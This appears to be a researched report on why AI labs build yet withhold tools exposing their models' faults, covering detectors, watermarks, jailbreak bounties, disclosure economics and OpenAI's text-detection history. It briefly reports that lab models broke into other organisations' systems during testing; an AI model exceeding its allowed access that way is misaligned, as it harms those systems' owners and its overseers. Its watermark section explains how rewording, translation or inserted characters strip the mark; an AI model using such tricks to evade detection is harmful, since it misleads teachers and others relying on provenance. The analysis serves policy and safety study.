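# Conflicting incentives when AI labs build tools that expose their own products' weaknesses

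## What are these tools, and why do a lab's interests pull both ways?

By August 2024, OpenAI had a reliable way to detect text written by its chatbot, ChatGPT, but had not released it. The Wall Street Journal learned of the tool from internal documents and people who knew the project. According to the part of its report that appears in OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, the detector had been ready for about a year, while employees wavered between a commitment to transparency and the desire to keep users.

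The detector was a self-scrutiny tool, meaning a detector, bounty, benchmark or report that an AI lab uses to expose the faults or misuse of its own model. The lab pays for the tool and decides who may use it and which findings to publish. It can lose customers by publishing, but it can also gain knowledge, trust and some standing with regulators. A lab therefore often has good reasons both to build such a tool and to keep quiet about what it finds.

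### Four kinds of tool

Detectors help people judge whether a text, image or recording came from an AI model. Some are classifiers, programs that use learned patterns to label an input as AI-written or human-written. Others look for a text watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the mechanism. A language model writes one word at a time, and where several words would serve equally well, it normally uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words, so anyone with the key can later check whether a text fits the pattern. A third technique, provenance metadata, attaches a signed record to a file to show which tool made or altered it. The usual standard for these records is C2PA, named after the coalition of companies that maintains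 it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions. Labs pay bounties to outsiders who find jailbreaks. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made the model answer five biological safety questions from a fresh chat without setting off its moderation system. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private and doubled the top reward.

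Hallucination benchmarks are sets of test questions with known answers that measure how often a model hallucinates, or presents a false statement as fact. A careful benchmark also counts abstentions, when the model says it does not know, because a model that always guesses can get more answers right than a cautious one while also stating more falsehoods. Misuse reports, the fourth kind of tool, are a lab's published accounts of how people abused its models, such as for fraud or hacking, and what the lab did in response.

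| Tool | What it does | Whom a bad result embarrasses | Who outside the lab can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Estimates whether a model produced a text, image or recording | Mostly the user; the company too, if the tool flags innocent people | For a watermark, only those to whom the lab gives a key or a detector; for an open classifier, anyone with samples of known origin |
| Jailbreak bounty | Pays outsiders to defeat the safeguards | The model, and the company that vouched for it | Participants, who may have to keep silent; others can attack the public model themselves |
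| Hallucination benchmark | Counts false answers and abstentions | The model | Anyone, if the lab publishes the questions and the grading method |
| Misuse report | Describes abuse and the lab's response | The abusers first, then the company whose model they used | Almost nobody, because the lab holds the logs; victims can confirm fragments |

A lab risks much less by publishing a misuse report than by publishing a detector, which exposes paying customers. The report mostly exposes people the lab no longer wants as customers, and it shows the lab catching them.

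The terms for outside testing vary just as much. Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers all prompts, model outputs and findings, so the public learns of a successful attack only if OpenAI allows it. Researchers who attack a model without an invitation risk losing their accounts unless the lab offers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a product in good faith.

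### Reasons to build and publish

The engineering benefits alone justify much of this work. A benchmark shows a lab's engineers where a model invents facts, and a bounty lets them repair a weakness before a criminal finds it. But a lab could get all of these benefits while keeping the results private.

Reputation is one reason for a lab to make these tools or their results public. When OpenAI launched a text detector for teachers in January 2023, O'Brien and Gecker (2023), in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*, described it as an attempt to curb ChatGPT's reputation as a "freewheeling cheating machine". Business customers also want reassurance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that broad adoption of AI over time requires trust based on credible scrutiny, especially where the stakes are high. They favour outside auditors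 and think third parties are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work. A lab that publishes its own results can therefore expect some trust, but probably less than if the same results came from an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a lab's models or checks its safety claims.

Candour can also win goodwill from regulators and their advisers. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, used the incidents to argue for a bill that would license outside verifiers, but still wrote that the companies "deserve credit" for telling the public.

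Staff who care about safety also push labs to release these tools. The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI employees who wanted to release the text detector, including some of its developers, thought the objections were minor compared with the good it could do. A company that overrules such people too often may lose them and have more trouble hiring others like them.

A tool that exposes a weakness can also serve as advertising for the lab that built it. OpenAI released a text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI said textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods the company had tested, including Google DeepMind's SynthID.

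### Reasons to hold back

Survey evidence supports the fear of losing users. Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes the Journal's account of a survey that OpenAI ran among ChatGPT users in April 2023. Almost three in ten said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival didn't. The condition about the rival matters a good deal, because if every lab marked its text, users who disliked watermarks would have no unmarked alternative to switch to.

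The same worry applies to any published fault. A lab that reports how often its model hallucinates may look worse than a competitor that reports nothing, even if the competitor's model is less accurate. How far this holds depends on whether customers treat silence as a bad sign, which economists have studied with formal models.

A tool can bring a lab bad press even when it works as intended. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would watermark the text of its Claude models. The technology blog Daring Fireball attacked the plan in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), which called it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up "an iota of clarity" to embed hidden clues. In response to questions about the plan, Anthropic explained the method and reported that its internal tests had found no effect on content, creativity or readability,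 though readers who object on principle may not care about the tests.

Documenting a fault creates legal risk for a lab, because a plaintiff may later use the record as evidence that the lab knew of the fault. Most large labs also have a safety framework, a written policy on which test results require particular safeguards or a halt, so a result that crosses one of its thresholds may delay a product.

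Lost sales, lawsuits and bad headlines are the company's own problem. Two other reasons for holding back protect other people as well. One is the danger of helping attackers. A working jailbreak for biological questions is of use to anyone who reads it until the lab has repaired the model, and a lab that kept the exact prompt secret for a time would be doing the public a service. (The secrecy is harder to defend when it extends to the bare fact that somebody succeeded.)

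The other reason is the danger of accusing innocent people. A detector's false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written essay in a thousand, teachers who run ten million such essays through it will get ten thousand false alarms. OpenAI gave this reason in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), saying that its watermark had a low false positive rate but would still produce many false positives in total when applied to large volumes of text.

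The company also worried that detection could stigmatise people who use AI for help with a second language. Some outside research supports this worry. In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie analysed 1,500 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, at three levels of AI assistance, and concluded that current watermarking techniques could disproportionately affect international students who use AI tools. In these cases the watermark would correctly show that a model had helped, and the harm would come from a teacher mistaking legitimate help for cheating.

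Competition is hard to place in either of the two groups of reasons. Willison argues that watermarking is ineffective and puts the lab that adopts it at a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat can switch to a model without a watermark. If that is right, the lab loses business and teachers gain little. But many students who cheat are not very determined, and a tool that caught only the careless ones could still help a school.

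### Withdrawing, understating and publicising

In this report, a lab can withdraw, understate or publicise a self-scrutiny tool. Withdrawing means ending the tool or never releasing it. Understating means releasing it with partial results, narrow coverage or restricted access. Publicising means promoting its results, good or bad. These terms describe what a lab does, whatever its motive, so a lab that restricts a tool for excellent reasons is still understating it. A tool can also change category. OpenAI's text watermarking, for example, went from withdrawn (unreleased in 2024) to understated (a limited release in 2026).

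Understating is the hardest of the three to notice because the lab still publishes something. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) examined leading labs' safety disclosures. They found that the labs rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards, and often reported results too vague to inform policy. Testing a model only with safeguards reveals little about what a user could do after jailbreaking it, and testing it only without them makes the product look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

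Selective disclosure is a form of understating in which a lab publishes favourable findings and leaves out unfavourable ones. It usually happens in the system card, which a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have incentives to present their systems in a good light. It also discusses the related worry of "safetywashing", in which an organisation meets formal metrics that do little to improve safety.

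### Why motive is hard to read from conduct

A lab might shut down a detector because it failed, because it worked and drove users away, or because it both performed poorly and drove users away. In the last case, the lab can truthfully cite the poor performance without mentioning the lost users. People within a company can also have different motives. At OpenAI, some employees wanted to release the text detector and others did not, and their reasons may have differed.

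Outsiders also see a skewed sample of cases, because they learn only about those that a lab disclosed or somebody leaked, and they can't tell how many others there are. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a lab softened or withheld negative findings. Freedman and Hadfield make the same point about the incidents of July 2026, which the public knows about because the companies chose to disclose them.

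Internal documents are probably the best evidence for separating the motives, because employees write them before anyone has to defend a decision in public. But they can still support both explanations. In the April 2023 survey that showed OpenAI it might lose users, 69% of respondents also expected detection technology to lead to false accusations. A manager who read those results would have found both a commercial reason and a public-spirited one, and the survey alone can't show which led to the decision.

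The Independent noted that OpenAI added its account of the watermark to an old blog post after the Journal had published its story. The timing also suggests that the press report prompted the disclosure, rather than a settled policy of openness. It does not show that OpenAI made up its reasons afterwards, because a spokeswoman had already told the Journal about the concern over non-native speakers.

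Comparing a tool with one that is just as flawed but more flattering to the lab, or at least less harmful to it, can be more informative. In May 2024 OpenAI invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to test a detector for pictures from its DALL·E 3 image generator. The detector caught about 98% of those pictures, but it also wrongly attributed to DALL·E 3 5–10% of the images that other companies' models had made. OpenAI published these error rates and let researchers study the tool, but it kept its text detector, which it called "highly accurate", to itself. Imperfection alone therefore can't explain the difference. But the two cases also differ in other ways. The image detector flagged fewer than 0.5% of pictures that no AI had made, a false alarm about an essay can damage a student's record, and OpenAI said it had put sound and images first because people widely considered them the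 greater risk.

A lab's behaviour once a law applies is another test, because the lab can no longer do nothing and its rivals must comply too. If a lab held back because it feared competitors who didn't mark their text, it should mark its own more readily where everybody must, and stay reluctant elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) announced watermarking in response to the Act, but OpenAI made it the default only for users in the EU. The company had been freer with other media. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) had introduced a public checking tool for images in May and extended it to audio in July.

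This pattern fits both the commercial explanation and caution about an unreliable technology. According to Abu-Fadel, OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use the text detector, partly because it can flag unmarked text by mistake or overlook a watermark. Under the same law, Anthropic chose to watermark text worldwide, but explained that it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region, so the choice may not reflect a more open policy.

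## What does economic theory predict that a lab will reveal?

A lab gains little by hiding a bad result if its customers assume the worst whenever it says nothing. Economists have worked out when customers should make that assumption, mostly by studying sellers of ordinary goods. Their models lead to fairly definite predictions about which results a lab will publish.

### Why silence should look like bad news

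*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the standard argument with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, but they know that the seller has counted. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least six", but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way and so gives the exact number.

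Economists use the term unravelling for a process in which each disclosure gives others a reason to disclose. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so an employer would treat each of them as a 2.9, and anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing. Once they do, the average of the remaining silent students falls to 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to reveal too. This continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by revealing.

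Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and may conceal any of them. Grossman shows that the result does not require competition. Even a monopolist ends up disclosing everything, because buyers are suspicious of a seller who withholds information.

This argument would remove the worry about selective disclosure by AI labs only if its strong assumptions held for them. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, lists these assumptions. Among other things, disclosure must be free, sellers must know their own quality, buyers must agree on what quality is, and buyers must draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

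Buyers must also be able to check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A lab's score on a public set of questions can be checked like the diamond's weight. Its claim to have caught most of the criminals using its model is closer to the doctor's, because only the lab has the logs.

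Grossman suggests that a warranty can take the place of disclosure when buyers can't verify quality directly. A carmaker may struggle to describe how well a car was built, but anyone can see when it breaks down, and a maker of bad cars would lose more by guaranteeing them. A jailbreak bounty works a little like a warranty, since a lab with weak safeguards should expect to pay out more often. The comparison is loose because rewards in the tens of thousands of dollars cost a large lab very little, and they go to the attacker instead of the customer.

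### When publishing is costly

To see how much a cost of publishing matters, suppose that a model's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The lab knows the number, while buyers know only the range and pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Publishing the number costs the lab 10, perhaps through lost users or legal risk.

A lab with quality q is left with q − 10 if it publishes. If all labs below q stay silent, the silent ones average q/2, and buyers pay them that amount. The lab at the margin does equally well either way:

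q − 10 = q/2, so q = 20.

Only labs worth more than 20 publish. Publishing costs 10, so a lab worth 30 keeps 20, which beats the 10 that buyers pay a silent lab. A lab worth 15 would keep only 5, so it stays silent.

Verrecchia's 1983 model is the classic version of this argument in finance, and Smith's notes give the general formula. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the disclosure threshold is twice the cost of disclosing.

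| Cost of publishing | Labs that publish | What buyers pay a silent lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All of them (the very worst gains nothing either way) | 0 |
| 10 | Those above 20 | 10 |
| 25 | Those above 50 | 25 |
| 40 | Those above 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | None | 50 |

As the cost of publishing rises, more labs stay silent, including better ones, so silence reflects less badly on a lab. At a cost of 50, even a perfect lab can't gain by publishing.

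Buyers pay 50 on average in every row of the table, because they guess correctly on average. Publishing therefore costs labs money and earns them nothing as a group. Smith points out that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. It publishes only because, once it has a good result, it doesn't want buyers to treat it like the firms that stay silent.

The cost to a lab depends partly on what its rivals do, as OpenAI's 2023 survey about watermarks suggested. If a rule binding every lab lowered the cost of publishing from 25 to 10, labs with quality between 20 and 50 would start to publish, even though their products had not improved.

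A company may be reluctant to disclose that its product is better than its competitors' if doing so would also reveal bad news about the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why every cigarette maker was reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others. Advertising the safest cigarette would still have reminded customers that cigarettes were dangerous. Similarly, a lab with the lowest hallucination rate might hesitate to advertise it if the figure would surprise people who thought chatbots rarely made things up.

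The example also treats the cost as fixed, an assumption that critics of these models have questioned. For a text detector, the cost probably rises with quality, since a more accurate detector drives away more users who want to hide their use of AI. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke outsiders to act against the firm. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only middling results and withholds both the worst and the best. This might help explain why OpenAI released one text detector in 2023 but withheld another that it called highly accurate.

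### When nobody knows whether the lab has run a test

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In 1985 Dye examined what happens when buyers can't be sure of this, and found that sellers with bad news can stay silent because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers with no news.

Suppose publishing is free but only half of 1,000 labs have tested their models. The 500 untested labs have nothing to publish, and their quality averages 50. Of the 500 tested labs, the roughly 207 with results below about 41 keep quiet, and their quality averages about 21. Buyers can't tell these labs from the untested ones, so they pay every silent lab the average for the combined group, about 41. A tested lab that scored 35 is therefore better off not publishing.

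In this case, Smith's general equation gives a threshold of 100√p / (1 + √p), where p is the share of labs without a result. Labs with results below the threshold stay silent. The threshold is 49 when 90% of labs are untested and 24 when 10% are. Even when only 1% are untested, labs with results below 9 can still hide them. No lab hides an above-average result, whatever the share of untested labs.

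Honest labs that haven't run the test lose out, because buyers pay them 41 when their average quality is 50. They would like to prove that they aren't hiding a result, but proving that a result doesn't exist is very hard. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that no private auditor could certify this. They think the state is more likely to succeed, because it can compel testimony under oath and back its demands for documents with criminal penalties.

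The four kinds of self-scrutiny tool differ a good deal in how easily outsiders can tell whether a lab is withholding something. Any customer can guess that a lab has measured how often its public model hallucinates, so silence should look bad. Few people could have guessed in early 2024 that OpenAI had a reliable text detector, so they had no reason to hold its silence against it until a newspaper reported on the tool. Misuse is even harder to judge from outside, because a lab that reports no fraud may have found none, may not have looked, or may have found plenty and said nothing.

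### When the audience is too trusting

Customers might also not be suspicious even when they have good reason to be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The researchers also asked both players what they believed about each other.

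Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so the information did not fully unravel. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback, so it made sense for senders to withhold bad news.

Even a minority of trusting buyers can have a large effect on disclosure. In the earlier example, where lab quality ranges from 0 to 100, suppose every lab has a result and can publish it for free. If a quarter of buyers assume a silent lab is average and pay it 50, while the rest reason correctly, labs with quality below 20 stay silent. The threshold is also 20 when every buyer is rational and publishing costs 10. If publishing is free and half the buyers are trusting, the threshold rises to 33.

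Evidence from other markets supports this. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have usually not disclosed their hygiene reports until regulators required them to. They also suggest that patients may stubbornly believe that their own hospital is above average, which would let a hospital with a poor score withhold it.

The finding about feedback matters for AI because most customers never learn the results that a lab withholds. They can't discover that they were too trusting unless somebody leaks the result or an outsider repeats the test. Large companies that test models before buying them should be harder to fool than students and casual users.

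### Choosing which results to publish

A lab may run dozens of tests on a model, and few readers will study them all. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts that a salesman holds, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. A careful buyer then assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. Suppose a lab runs 20 equally important tests and announces five scores, the lowest of which is 80. Readers should assume that the other 15 scores are 80 or less. If they take the five scores as typical, they will overrate the model, even though each score is accurate.

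Sellers can also choose how much detail to give. *Test Design* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market in which sellers choose what information to provide. A pass does not distinguish a product that barely met the standard from one that easily beat it. The equivalent for an AI lab is to state that a model stayed below a danger threshold without giving its score or how far below it was.

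Vague tests also help a lab with something to hide. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes a later result by Verrecchia in which firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information harms them more. A lab with only a rough estimate of its model's faults therefore loses less by withholding it.

### Whether to run the test at all

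A lab that expects a test result to cause trouble can choose not to run the test. This is the main problem with the obvious remedy for labs withholding results, a law that requires them to publish what they find.

In the market where half of the labs have tested, buyers pay 41 to a lab that publishes no score. Without a duty to disclose, a lab that runs the test can therefore publish a score above 41 and hide a lower one, which earns it about 59 on average. An untested lab earns 41, so the test is worth about 17 to a lab before it knows the result.

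Now suppose the law requires every lab to publish whatever results it has. Buyers then know that a silent lab has no results to hide, so they pay it 50. A lab that runs the test is paid its score, which also averages 50. The test is therefore worth nothing to the lab, and even a small cost will deter it from testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's richer model, firms can adjust their prices after learning the result, so a test keeps some value under a duty to disclose. But they find that its value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure, so firms gather less information.

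According to Polinsky and Shavell, Kronman stressed in 1978 that a duty to disclose could discourage people from gathering information about risks. Matthews and Postlewaite later studied the question with a formal model in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984; journal version 1985). Dranove and Jin connect the paper's result with costly testing and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. But testing is free in Matthews and Postlewaite's own model, as Polinsky and Shavell note. A duty to disclose can discourage even a free test because buyers then accept that a silent seller doesn't know its product's quality. If disclosure were voluntary, they would assume that the seller had tested the product and found it bad, so the seller would have to test and publish the result.

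A duty to disclose test results would lead AI labs to avoid testing only under certain conditions. First, the duty must apply only to results that already exist. If the law also requires the test and specifies how to run it, a lab will find it much harder to avoid learning about its model's weaknesses. Second, customers must be willing to buy an untested model, which a hospital or a bank might refuse to do. Third, the authorities must be able to find hidden results. Otherwise, a lab can keep testing in private and conceal what it finds.

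The effect of a duty to disclose also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that customers who expect full compensation don't care what the firm discloses, so voluntary and compulsory disclosure have the same effect. Under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it was careless, a duty to disclose discourages testing, just as it does when there is no liability.

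The strongest reason to doubt that labs would stop testing is that their engineers need the results to fix the models. The simple example leaves out this benefit. A duty to publish would probably have more effect on tests whose results mainly embarrass the lab, and on how formally a lab records its findings.

Compulsory disclosure can distort the tests that firms still run. Dranove and Jin describe how report cards on death rates may encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, and how a duty to report one aspect of quality may lead firms to neglect others. A lab that had to publish one hallucination score could tune its model to that test and ignore errors elsewhere. However, Polinsky and Shavell find that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on whether the extra testing that firms do under a voluntary system makes up for the bad results they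 withhold.

### Predictions about labs

Real managers disclose more bad news than these models can explain. Smith cites a 2020 study of company forecasts by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that found this. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they delay. Both motives could apply to AI labs, so the following predictions describe only tendencies.

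1. Labs will promote tools that compare them well with rivals, and will go quiet about those tools when a rival overtakes them. A lab that kept publicising a benchmark on which it trailed would be evidence against this.
2. Labs will often report results without the figures needed to judge them, such as the number of attempts, the false positive rate or the score behind a "pass". The prediction fails if labs regularly publish these figures for poor results as well as good ones.
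3. Labs will be most selective where outsiders can't tell whether a result exists. Internal detectors and misuse logs should therefore yield fewer unflattering findings than benchmarks that anyone can rerun. Embarrassing findings that a lab volunteers, when nobody knew to ask, count against this. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 may be an example, although the organisations affected might have revealed them anyway.
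4. A lab that holds back a tool for fear of losing users will release it more readily once its rivals must do the same, but mainly in the places where the rule applies. If it still resists when every rival is bound, lost users were probably not its main concern.
5. Where a duty to publish covers only results that already exist, labs will run fewer of the tests that could embarrass them, or will make those tests narrower. If testing holds steady or grows after such a duty takes effect, the benefits of knowing have outweighed the cost of having to tell.

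## Why did OpenAI withdraw one text detector and hold back another?

Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI worked on two ways to recognise AI-written text. The first was a classifier that could judge text from any source. OpenAI released it in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. The second, a watermark for ChatGPT's own output, worked much better, but OpenAI did not release it. Some of the same people worked on both. Scott Aaronson, who designed the watermark, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who built the prototype, were among the four people who wrote the post launching the classifier.

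### The classifier of 2023

OpenAI released the classifier on 31 January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT, partly because teachers wanted a way to tell whether students were using the chatbot. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on synthetic media, OpenAI (2024) added that other detectors were already circulating and that their makers had not explained how poorly they worked on short texts, lightly edited texts or languages other than English. OpenAI wanted to offer an imperfect tool and explain its limits.

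According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier was a language model trained on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by AI. The AI texts came from other organisations' models as well as OpenAI's own, so students could not rely on a rival chatbot to avoid detection.

On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written ones "likely AI-written" and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters and was sometimes confident but wrong. The company told users not to treat the result as their main evidence.

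The classifier's 9% false positive rate can mean that most of the students it flags are innocent. If a teacher checks 100 essays, 20 of them AI-written, the classifier flags about 5 of those 20 and about 7 of the 80 that students wrote themselves. About 7 of the 12 flagged students are therefore innocent. This proportion depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all the essays that are AI-written.

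| AI-written essays in 100 | AI-written essays flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 8.6 | 87% |
| 20 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 58% |
| 50 | 13.0 | 4.5 | 26% |

A flag is more likely right than wrong only if more than about 26 in 100 essays are AI-written. The teacher also learns very little when an essay passes. In the class with 20 AI-written essays, about 15 of them pass, so roughly 17% of the unflagged essays are AI-written, compared with 20% of all essays before the test.

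These calculations assume that the classifier performed the same on ordinary essays as on OpenAI's test set. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) found a different weakness when it tested the tool on academic abstracts. The classifier gave no useful answer for nearly half of the human-written computer science abstracts, rating 45.3% as unclear. It rated 51% as unlikely or very unlikely to be AI-written and 3.7% as possibly AI-written. None got the strongest label, so a teacher who acted only on that label would not have accused any of these writers.

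On the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson recalled that people had found such detectors flagging the Declaration of Independence, Shakespeare and parts of the Bible as possibly AI-written. He attributed these errors partly to old-fashioned English, but he also saw a more basic problem: a language model's whole purpose is to predict what a person would write, so a given classifier should get worse as the models get better.

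OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy". It had published the accuracy figures on the day of the launch, so they alone don't explain why it acted in July. According to the case study, OpenAI had also received feedback about the errors and was concerned that people would rely on the tool for consequential decisions despite the warnings.

Little evidence supports a commercial explanation for the withdrawal. The tool missed three-quarters of AI-written text, so it can't have worried many users. It also covered rivals' models, so it gave users little reason to leave ChatGPT for another chatbot. Embarrassment over the tool's failure may have played a part, but its poor accuracy and the risk to people who trusted it are enough to explain the decision.

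### How the watermark works

Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who took leave to work at OpenAI in 2022. He described the watermark publicly that November, in a talk he later posted as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*.

He had considered a simpler method, in which OpenAI would store everything ChatGPT wrote and check suspicious texts against the database. But students edit what they copy, so the database would have to report partial matches, and a clever person could use those to learn what other people had been asking ChatGPT. A watermark avoids this risk because it doesn't require a database of ChatGPT's writing.

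A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the company's server picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's method replaces the random draw without changing the probabilities.

A function that depends on a secret key gives each candidate token a number between 0 and 1, based on the candidate and the few tokens before it (OpenAI was using runs of five tokens in 2023). The same run always produces the same number, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key. The server picks the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p), where r is the candidate's number and p is its probability.

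Suppose the model has written "The weather today is" and has three candidates for the next word:

| Candidate | Probability p | Secret number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| pleasant | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| fine | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The server writes "pleasant". The exponent makes unlikely words harder to select, so "fine" would have needed a secret number above 0.93. Aaronson proved that, to anyone who can't see the pattern in the secret numbers, each word still appears with exactly the probability the model assigned it. Over many different contexts, "lovely" appears half the time, as it would without a watermark, so the method need not make the writing any worse.

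The detector needs only the finished text and the key, not the student's prompt or the model's probabilities. It uses the key to compute the secret number r for each token, then adds up log(1/(1−r)) over all of them. A number close to 1 adds a lot to this score. For example, "pleasant", with 0.90, adds 2.3. In text without the watermark, the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a token adds 1 on average. The watermark favors tokens with high numbers, so the total for watermarked text is larger than chance would explain.

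A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text because a single high number can occur by chance. Suppose the model had two equally good choices for every token in a 200-token passage. Without a watermark, the score would average 200 and typically vary by about 14 either way. With a watermark, it would average 300, which is about seven times that variation above the ordinary average and extremely unlikely to happen by chance. A watermarked 20-token sentence would average 30 instead of 20, with a typical variation of 4.5, and many sentences without a watermark would score as high.

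The model must also have a real choice of words. After "The ball rolls down the", Aaronson says, the model gives "hill" a probability of more than 99%, so the key has almost no influence. A list of the first 200 prime numbers leaves little room for a signal except in the spacing. If the model had two good choices at only one token in five, the 200-token passage would average 220, too close to 200 to judge with confidence. It would take 5,000 tokens to get as clear a signal as before.

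Aaronson's theorem gives the general rule. The number of tokens needed grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/α),

where δ is the average amount of free choice per token (its entropy, in technical terms) and α is the chance of a wrong verdict that the user will accept. Halving the free choice quadruples the length needed. Extra certainty is cheap by comparison, since cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% takes only half as much text again. In practice, Aaronson reported, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for the prototype.

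### Removing the mark and keeping the key

The watermark survives light editing because most five-token runs stay intact. Rearranging paragraphs breaks only the runs that cross paragraph boundaries. But one changed word can break five runs, and if someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only about 24% of the runs survive. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that detection of the watermark OpenAI shipped in 2026 falls to 17% after a change of that size. Shorter runs would survive editing better, but they would make it easier to notice which combinations the model favours.

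Some attacks remove the signal completely. A student can ask for an essay in French and put it through Google Translate, or have a different model reword it. OpenAI later described an even easier trick, in which the student asks ChatGPT to insert a special character between every two words and then deletes the characters. Each word choice depends on the key and on a run of text that includes those characters, so the runs in the cleaned text carry no signal. Aaronson had acknowledged in the 2022 lecture that enough effort would defeat the method.

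OpenAI also had to decide who could check for the mark. If it published the key, anyone could test a text without relying on the company. But a cheat could then keep editing an essay until the check no longer found the mark, and a malicious company could put OpenAI's watermark on vile text to make it look like ChatGPT's work. If OpenAI kept the key secret, outsiders would have to take its word for the result. The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked how the police could know that OpenAI had run the check on a text that would get the company into trouble. Aaronson replied that he would like a scheme in which anyone could detect the mark but only OpenAI could add it, but he did not know how to build one.

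### Two years of debate

In November 2022, Aaronson hoped OpenAI would include the watermark in future releases. A student in the audience asked, to laughter, whether it could wait until after their graduation in May 2026. OpenAI released its first text watermark in October 2026.

The public therefore knew from 2022 that a prototype existed. In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated the tool for about two years and that it had been ready for use for about one. A person familiar with the project said that releasing it was just a matter of "pressing a button" (The Decoder, 2024). By this account, OpenAI had a working replacement at around the time it withdrew the classifier. In its withdrawal notice, OpenAI said only that it was "researching more effective provenance techniques for text". The March 2024 case study mentioned that OpenAI had hired a researcher in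 2022 to work on text watermarking, but not that the work had produced a method.

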